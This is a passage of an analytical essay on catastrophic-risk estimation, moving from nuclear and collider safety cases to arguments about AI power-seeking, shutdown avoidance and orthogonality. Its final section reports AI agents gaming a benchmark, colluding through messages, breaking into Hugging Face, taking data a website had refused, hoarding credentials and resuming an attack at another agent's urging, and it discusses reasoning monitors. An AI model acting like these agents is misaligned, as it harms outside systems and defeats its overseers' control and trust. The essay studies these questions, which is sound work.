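Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, worked out the energy balance in a 1946 report, the year after the first bomb test. The reaction can spread only if heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they used a deliberately pessimistic guess. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by less at very high ones. Experiments in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than they had assumed.

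The one probability on record is hard to take seriously. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for this number in the 1946 report. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large. If Compton meant what Buck reported, then with 2.3 billion people alive at the time, he was willing to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives on behalf of a public that knew nothing about the bomb.

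Particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused collisions at least as violent for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this they calculated upper bounds on the risk that hold if their assumptions are correct, though the true risk might be zero.

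Even a small bound on a risk can allow a large expected loss when everyone's life is at stake. One group's main bound, two in 100 million over ten years, allowed for up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. A second group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000. An early version of the second group's paper said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew that claim after Kent criticised it, and relied on theoretical arguments instead. Kent calculated that the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion per year to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety.

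The argument from the Moon and stars had another gap. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it in 2005, after RHIC had run for five years. People can live only on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if natural collisions destroyed most others. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

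For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create a microscopic black hole. In 2008 two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, argued that the collider was safe. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it could be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. Even then, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no probability of a black-hole disaster, though Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The collider has run for years without harming anyone outside it.

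| Case | What people knew | Who judged | Estimate or bound | What they did | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1933 | The idea of a chain reaction, but no suitable element | Rutherford and Szilard | "Moonshine"; Fermi later said 10% | Szilard kept his patent secret | Atomic bombs in 1945 |
| Igniting the air, 1942–46 | The physics and the bomb, but not the rate of nitrogen fusion | The bomb's own physicists, in secret | Energy losses exceed gains | Tested the bomb | No ignition |
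| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A working method with unknown effects | The researchers themselves | None | Paused, then graded their precautions | No known disaster |
| Grey goo, 1986 | The arithmetic of copying, but no design | Drexler and his critics | None | Drexler revised the warning in 2004 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Colliders, 1999–2008 | The full design, and natural collisions to compare | Physicists | For RHIC, from 1 in 100,000 per decade to 1 in a trillion per year | Ran the machines | No disaster |
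| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | The biology of ordinary bacteria, but no complete method | 38 researchers, some from the field | No probability; at least a decade away | Called on everyone not to make them | Nobody has made one |

### Castle Bravo and the chance of a flawed argument

Los Alamos was right about the air, but its scientists later badly underestimated how powerful a hydrogen bomb would be. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb with a new solid fuel, in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) gives the predicted yield as equivalent to five to six million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 million tons. Radioactive powder fell on inhabited islands, where people took it for snow and played in it, and on a Japanese fishing boat, where one of the 23 crew later died.

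The fuel contained two forms of lithium. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider dispute, recounts that the designers' model left out the reactions of the heavier form, lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium. In the explosion, neutrons struck the lithium-7 and produced more fuel. The same error caused a second bomb, Castle Romeo, to exceed its predicted yield threefold. The full story of the miscalculation was still secret sixty years later, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

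Castle Bravo is an example of model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong. Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. The underlying theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The theory may be right but the model built on it may omit something, as the Castle Bravo model omitted the lithium-7. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

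Their formula shows how such errors affect a very small risk. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the safety argument is sound. The calculated risk is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. People need to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether the argument is sound or not. Since the argument must be either sound or flawed, and cannot be both, the two probabilities add up:

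P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that their argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. Imagine a billion such experiments. About 999 million have sound safety arguments, and roughly one of these ends in catastrophe. The other million have flawed arguments, and about 1,000 of these end in catastrophe. The total is about 1,001 in a billion, or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the experiments with flawed arguments.

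A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. One of the safety arguments for RHIC had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about three in 1,000.

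The total risk depends heavily on the risk given a flawed argument, which is much harder to estimate. If that risk were also one in a billion, the flaw would make no difference to the total. A bad argument for safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument for RHIC, they still found a tiny risk. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought it overconfident to assume this without a further argument. A physicist could reply that 0.15% is already a very high chance for a disaster that no established theory predicts.

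Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no proof that this is safe can be perfect. They see no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Where there is a plausible mechanism, independent arguments for safety help, because a disaster could happen only if all of them failed. The layered safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gets its strength from this.

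Few people claim that the risk from strong AI is as low as one in a billion. Ng comes closer than most, putting the risk of human extinction at one in 10 million over a century. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that his reasoning is flawed, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is, the total risk is about one in 100,000, a hundred times his figure. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10%. Someone who is almost certain of catastrophe should lower their estimate, because their argument may be flawed too.

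### Which past cases count as evidence?

In a public debate in 2023, LeCun listed old alarms that now look foolish. Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and early critics of the railway thought passengers would be unable to breathe at speed. The suggested lesson is that people usually exaggerate the dangers of a new technology and are probably doing it again with AI.

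This argument suffers from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test. The list includes writing, printing and trains because they turned out to be safe enough to keep, and it omits hydrogen airships because the people who thought them too dangerous for passengers were right. Lists of famous disasters have the opposite bias. Anyone who thinks first of Castle Bravo, asbestos and leaded petrol will find almost any invention frightening.

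A fairer test would start with warnings as people made them and count how many came true. Even that would be difficult, because a false alarm and a successful precaution can look the same afterwards. If the biologists of 1975 had faced a real danger and contained it, the decades that followed might have been just as free of incidents.

It would also be a mistake to put the chance of a catastrophe from strong AI at one in six just because one of these six technologies led to one. Writers on risk return to these cases because they are dramatic, and we don't yet know how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. No historian could describe a technology that had killed everyone, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that one is unlikely.

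The cases are more useful for comparing how much the judges knew. In most of them, people understood the physics or biology far better than anyone understands strong AI. The collider physicists had a complete machine to examine and billions of years of natural collisions to compare it with. Whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air depended on one energy balance. Nobody has a comparable equation for what a strong AI would do, so neither side can offer the kind of bound on the risk that the physicists did.

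Nuclear energy in 1933 and grey goo in 1986 are closer to strong AI as it stood in 2017, because in both cases people could describe a mechanism but not build it. Nuclear energy led to bombs within twelve years, while no one has built grey goo in forty. AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear energy, and more as it stood in 1939 than in 1933, because companies now have working systems that are rapidly becoming more capable.

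## What can be inferred about a machine whose design is unknown?

In 1933 Leo Szilard worked out what a chain reaction would do without knowing which element could sustain one. Several writers have tried to reason about strong AI in the same way, from properties that any such machine would have, whatever its design. If they succeed, LeCun's comparison with making a turbojet safe in 1930 is much weaker, because people could learn something about the danger before anyone knew how to build the machine.

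Most of these arguments are about agents, meaning systems that have goals and choose the actions they expect will best achieve them. A machine might be very intelligent without being an agent. As the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*, it could perhaps play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual reply that people will build agents because agents can replace human labour, and that companies are already building them.

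### From the human brain to an intelligence explosion

The least controversial argument, which Bach drew from the brain, is that a physical system can have general intelligence because one already does. Extending this argument to superintelligence requires a further premise, that the brain is not the best possible arrangement of matter for intelligence. This is very plausible, because evolution had to produce a brain that fits through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and engineers face neither limit.

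In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes his conclusion that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

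Good's definition implies the better machine but not the explosion, because improvements might get harder to find. Suppose the first round of redesign makes a machine better by one unit, and each later round achieves half as much as the one before. The total gain then never reaches two units. If each round instead achieves 10% more than the one before, the gain is about 16 units after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty. We can't determine from a definition of intelligence which case is closer to the truth, since that depends on how much computing power and how many slow experiments each improvement requires. Anthropic's use of Claude in its own research shows that the process can start, but not how far it will go.

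### Can a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

In 2012 Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, great intelligence doesn't guarantee good intentions, and Good's proviso matters. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples included counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. Russell uses the analogy of a self-driving car, which accepts any address as its destination and won't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

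The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and many possible things are unlikely. LeCun made this point in a post that Muehlhauser (2016) answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun compared a robot takeover to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off, which engineers could build but never would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of defending the thesis as a mere possibility and then treating hostile AI as likely. Arguing that way is a mistake, because the thesis on its own shows only that a very intelligent machine need not be good.

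Müller and Cannon think that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the claim that it could have any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

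Their example is an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. To be dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think of that couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to as well.

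Russell had already answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. A machine may understand that its plan causes problems for people, but if its objective gives those problems no weight, it has no reason to change the plan. A poker player can know how much the others hate losing and use that knowledge to beat them. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they want an argument for it. Philosophers since Hume and Kant have disagreed about whether knowing what is right is enough to motivate someone to do it.

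The objection makes the orthogonality thesis less certain for machines that can reflect, but it doesn't remove the danger. To remove it, reflection would have to lead every very capable machine to goals that are good for us, which is a much stronger claim than saying it might do so. Müller and Cannon themselves say that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

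### What an objective leaves out

A machine can do harm even with an ordinary goal. Russell, quoted by Muehlhauser, observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may get exactly what they asked for and hate the result, as King Midas did.

Suppose a machine divides 100 hours of staff time in a warehouse between packing parcels and checking the equipment. Its objective counts only parcels, and each hour of packing produces ten. The best plan is 100 hours of packing and no checks, although nobody told the machine to neglect safety. Russell was right to write "often" rather than "always", because this result depends on two conditions. Checks must compete with packing for the same hours, and the objective must reward every extra parcel. If the objective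 is instead to pack exactly 500 parcels, packing takes 50 hours, and the machine has no reason either to skip the checks or to carry them out in the remaining 50.

In his best-known example, people ask a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence would understand instructions so crudely. When he put the case to GPT-4o, an older language model, it refused to consider infecting anyone. Thorstad's reply is a good objection to the idea of a machine that follows one formula literally. But a refusal in conversation is limited evidence about what a far more capable agent would do, and developers still have to reward what they can measure. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for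 seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

LeCun has often said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of goals, so a machine could try to preserve itself without being built to. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012, listing five such means: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid it, because it can work out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Russell adds that a superintelligent machine would think of the off switch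 before we reached for it.

Philosophers have questioned individual items on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Gallow's calculations nevertheless support Bostrom on this item. An agent decides whether to keep a goal while it still has it, and can foresee that a later self with another goal would do less to achieve the present one. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a more general difficulty. The argument depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal, and he concludes that the leading philosophical accounts of this don't support the frightening version.

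Thorstad mainly objects that people use one name for three claims of very different strength: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents are therefore likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money, for example, is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

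Gallow makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he values his time more than the wealth. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to hoard resources. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with far fewer drawbacks than a person can. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that there would be few has already assumed something about the machine's goals. This is a good answer about drawbacks, but a superintelligence would probably also have a better chance of success, which depends on its abilities rather than its goals.

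### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced such examples with a proof. A small case illustrates the main idea. A machine must go left or right at a fork and can't come back. If it goes left, it ends in state D, where it is off for good. If it goes right, it can continue to any one of three end states, A, B or C, where it keeps running but does something different in each.

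A goal here is a ranking of the four end states from best to worst, without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, and a machine that acts perfectly on its goal heads for the state it ranks first.

| State that comes first | Number of rankings | Best choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Right |
| B | 6 | Right |
| C | 6 | Right |
| D (off) | 6 | Left |

Going right is best for 18 goals, and going left is best for 6. If there were 999 end states on the right, staying on would be best for 99.9% of goals.

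The proof doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a goal favours going left, swapping the values it gives to D and A produces a goal that favours going right. Every goal that favours the left has its own partner of this kind, so such goals can never be a majority. The same reasoning covers goals that specify how much better one state is than another, and goals with ties.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many goals. If the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that goes left can reach only one end state and gets 1/2 on average. An agent that goes right can choose the best of three, which is worth 3/4 on average. The right branch therefore gives more power, and it is the better choice for most goals.

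The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent always makes the best possible choice for its goal.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of them.
- The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, so that relabelling the states makes the smaller branch fit inside it.
- Every way of reassigning the values among the states counts equally.
- For the general result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future.

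Even under such assumptions, more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one route leads to three end states and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first route gives more power but is best for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for the rest. They also point out that real systems seldom observe everything or act optimally, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

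### How strong is the tendency?

Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown also doesn't show that it would take control of humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad notes that their results are equally consistent with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

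He also shows that the result depends heavily on how people divide up the outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a sealed region of 30 states in each of which the machine harmlessly counts sheep. The count at the fork is now 30 to 3, so about 91% of goals favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If we accept this reasoning, we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. We might instead reject it because a sensible machine would see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another, but then counting states was already a poor guide to the machine's behaviour.

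This is a serious problem for the count, but less of one for the coffee robot, which can't fetch anything from Dreamland either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in reply to Gallow. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown makes the agent less successful, whatever proportion of possible goals have that requirement. The paper concedes that this gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict that it will, because it may have stronger reasons to allow it.

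Gallow asks how strong the tendency is if we know nothing about an agent's goals. He treats the value of each outcome as a random number that is unrelated to the others. When there are only two options in a one-off decision, each is then equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them brings power. With three or more, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. If the value of a single outcome has a standard deviation of σ, the expected value of an option has a standard deviation of

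σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. For a certain outcome this is σ. For an even chance of four outcomes it is σ/2, because good and bad results tend to average out. Options that vary more are more often the best available, and also more often the worst.

The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Trying to seize power from humans would usually leave a lot to chance, so this bias may count against it.

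Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later. At the fork, his method gives the same answer as Turner's, because the machine has four complete plans, each equally likely to be best, and three begin by going right. Their overall results differ mainly because real decisions rarely look like a free choice between one option and three. But Gallow's assumption that values are unrelated probably makes the tendency look too weak. Someone who wants paperclips values millions of slightly different worlds for the same reason, and more steel would help in nearly all of them.

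Tarsney offers the fullest reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He drops the assumption of unrelated values and measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney argues that survival usually fits this description, since an agent that survives can generally still choose to do nothing, while money and energy fit it less closely.

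He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such an agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because in the second it still has a 1/6 chance of getting that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent we face, we can't say which position it will choose.

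The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents unless they could already expect very good results without it or the attempt would require a great sacrifice. The tendency to seek power therefore matters most for a single system far ahead of everyone else, and much less among many rivals, none of which can expect that much control.

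A machine can gain power without people losing any. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict begins when they want different things and stop deferring to each other.

### Does training make the count irrelevant?

The most damaging objection to every argument that counts possible goals is that an AI's goals are not chosen at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Each further crime added to his options, such as blackmailing or murdering her, raises the proportion of possible value systems that favour crime. But his chance of committing a crime stays the same, because his upbringing and character were not chosen at random. Similarly, a machine that learns from a reasonably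 good selection of human writing and feedback may be very unlikely to have most of the goals counted.

In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner agreed that Turner's work concerns possible agents as a whole, not any particular trained one, but pointed out that Victoria Krakovna had extended the work towards trained agents. In a 2023 paper, Krakovna and János Kramár considered only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They showed that if the agent learns one of these goals at random, as they assumed, it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

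In the fork example, suppose that training teaches the machine to prefer A to B but doesn't cover being off (D). Twelve of the 24 rankings fit this training, and D comes first in three of them, so the chance that the machine accepts shutdown is still 25%, as it was before training. Suppose instead that the developers teach it to prefer being off to A and to B, but forget about C. Eight rankings fit, and D comes first in six, so the chance rises to 75%. A few well-chosen lessons can therefore change acceptance from unlikely to likely. Both percentages assume that all rankings that fit the training are equally likely. A real system might instead generalise from A and B to C, which would make it more likely to accept shutdown, or it might learn something that nobody intended.

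Thorstad expects broad training to make strange generalisations rarer. In one experiment, an agent that learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests, but it was a simple program that had learned nothing else. He writes that no known failure of this kind comes close to the scale that a catastrophe would require. This gives some reassurance about present methods, but less about a machine that acts in situations its developers could not test.

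Training can also leave a problem when it succeeds. Suppose developers give a machine exactly the goal they intended, such as finding a cure for a disease without hurting anyone. It can't reach that goal if someone switches it off, so it has some incentive to avoid being switched off. Developers would also have to teach it to accept correction, and to care about that more than about reaching its goal.

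### Flint's argument from shifts in power

In 2021, AI safety researcher Alex Flint tried to make a case for concern about advanced AI that assumes as little as possible. He argued that whoever or whatever has the most power has a large influence on the future, that advanced AI could shift that power rapidly, and that nothing guarantees the result will be good for us. He concluded that people should be concerned about the shift even if they have no theory of goals, agents or intelligence.

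The argument avoids some objections that apply to the others. The writer Kevin Kelly, for example, has claimed that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, yet their survival depends on us. One group can gain power over another even if their intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale.

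Flint's argument is so general that it predicts very little. Rapid shifts in power have helped some people and ruined others, and a shift caused by AI might benefit whichever humans control the machines. The argument also needs evidence that the shift would happen too fast for people to correct mistakes. It is a reason to watch closely, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of disaster.

### Sorting the conclusions

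The arguments differ in how much a person must know about the machine before relying on them.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can be as intelligent as a human | Almost nothing | The brain is a physical system |
| Shutdown makes a machine less likely to achieve its goal | Being an agent | The goal takes time to achieve and isn't shutdown itself |
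| Great intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | Being an agent | Reflection doesn't always lead to good goals |
| Improvement becomes an explosion | The design | Each round of redesign helps enough with the next |
| Things missing from the objective go to extremes | The design | The objective is fixed and has no upper limit, and the missing things compete with it |
| The machine resists shutdown or takes control | The design and the situation | It has a good chance of success and no stronger reason to defer to people |
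| A particular machine probably has a dangerous goal | The training method | How the machine generalises from its rewards and data |

Ng was therefore too pessimistic in 2015 when he saw no productive way to work on the danger. Building an agent that lets people switch it off is a problem for almost any design, and researchers could already state it in 2008, so it is a fair counterpart to the air supply in Russell's Mars analogy. But LeCun is right that some questions had to wait. Nobody could calculate from these arguments how likely a catastrophe was, because that depends on how developers would train a strong AI, which nobody knew in 2017.

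## Did the arguments made before large language models fit the systems that were then built?

Arguments about an unknown machine are predictions, and people can now check some of them against real systems. A prediction deserves credit only if it could have been wrong. The claim that AI might behave in unexpected ways was almost certain to be right, but Steve Omohundro made a prediction in 2008 that could more easily have been wrong. He wrote that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

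Much of the early writing came from MIRI, the safety nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. LeCun and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were among the best-known sceptics. Between 2008 and 2017 the two sides expected roughly the following.

| Question | Worried writers | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| How would engineers build it? | They would give it an explicit objective, or a procedure for learning one (MIRI) | By methods nobody had yet found (LeCun) |
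| Would it grasp what people mean? | Yes, once it was superintelligent, but it might not care (Yudkowsky) | Yes, if it was clever enough to threaten anyone (Brooks) |
| Would it game its objective? | Often (Russell, Bostrom) | Only dangerously if engineers made many stupid mistakes (LeCun) |
| Would it resist shutdown? | Yes, without special precautions (Omohundro) | No, unless someone built in the instinct (LeCun) |
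| How suddenly would it improve? | Perhaps within days, once it could improve itself (Yudkowsky, Bostrom) | Slowly, with any danger decades or centuries away (LeCun, Brooks) |

### Knowing what people want

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) reviews MIRI's earlier writing to see how well it has held up. MIRI's writers often imagined a machine that follows its objective literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, you want your mother out of a burning building and wish for her to be further from its centre, without specifying that she should be unharmed. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, who headed MIRI, used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* as an example. Mickey Mouse sets the broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which Soares called pretty realistic for a fictional AI.

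Language models rarely make that kind of mistake. Their developers never write down everything people value, because the network learns most of it from text. Any leading model in 2026 has learned that you want your mother alive. MIRI had foreseen part of this. In its 2017 technical agenda, it observed that nobody can write a rule for finding cats in pictures, but a system can learn to find them from examples. It suggested that a machine might learn human values the same way. But MIRI got the order of events wrong. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of the two had predicted AI would become so fluent before it could match people in general science.

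Barnett argued that this success counts against the older case for concern. He separated the problem of producing a usable guide to which outcomes are good from that of making an AI care about the guide. MIRI had expected both to be hard. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could already answer moral questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and people could check its answers. Barnett did not claim that this made AI safe, since making an AI care about the guide remained unsolved.

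Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part had always been getting human values into the machine's preferences, and that knowing those values was not enough. Another critic pointed out that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and that nobody would call this a solution.

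Barnett has the better case on the history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and it turned out to be much easier than that suggests. But Yudkowsky's distinction has held up well. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they wrote out their reasoning as they worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of them noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but carried on because it still needed a solution to its task. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused its request, and wrote several times about whether this was ethical. Brooks was right that a capable machine would notice when it was causing problems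 but, as Russell argued, noticing might not stop it.

The agents' knowledge of right and wrong had some influence on what they did. Some of those that came across the attack on Hugging Face called it unethical and refused to join in. In 2023, a commenter on Barnett's essay had written that current models care about human preferences to some extent, but that they might not keep caring when they run for a long time as agents. The events of 2026 suggest that only some of them will.

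Early fluency has also helped with safety in a way that MIRI's defenders doubted. When one of them asked for an example, another commenter suggested making AI systems write out their reasoning in words people can read. Companies now use other AI models to monitor this reasoning. OpenAI was not monitoring the tests that led to the July attack, but it later found that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

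### Gaming the score

Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. By 2016, researchers had seen a program in a boat-racing game do this by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The bolder prediction was that smarter systems would keep reward hacking and get better at it.

That prediction has come true. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks them to find and exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Each of those tasks was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). The agents looked for the answers online and attacked other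 companies' systems to find them.

Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, explained that if a scoring program doesn't detect the cheating, it still rewards the system, which makes the system more likely to cheat again. Russell's point about incomplete objectives applies here, though more to how an AI is scored in training than to a goal written into the finished machine.

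The agents were much less efficient than the machines in the old arguments. Most of them already had the right answer to their task. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checks how an agent found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the extra effort didn't raise their scores. They also interfered with each other. An agent that perfectly maximised its score would have stopped days earlier, which suggests that theorems about optimal agents are only a rough guide to systems like these.

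Bostrom's list of means that are useful for almost any goal also had mixed success as a prediction. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which looks much like the resource acquisition that he and Omohundro expected. Omohundro's robot that breaks into other machines no longer seems far-fetched. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi discussed an internal model that OpenAI took offline that summer and found none of its failures exactly unexpected. But Bostrom also predicted that agents would tend to keep their present goals, and these agents readily adopted goals from each other. One agent paused because it thought it should not harm real systems, then continued when another agent sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

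In a 2016 post that Muehlhauser reproduces, LeCun wrote that robots could take over the world only through "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and zero regard for safety. Nothing close to a takeover has happened, but several mistakes coincided in July 2026 at a company that spends heavily on safety. Training had rewarded cheating, and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. LeCun was right about what an accident would require, but he seems to have been too confident that one was improbable.

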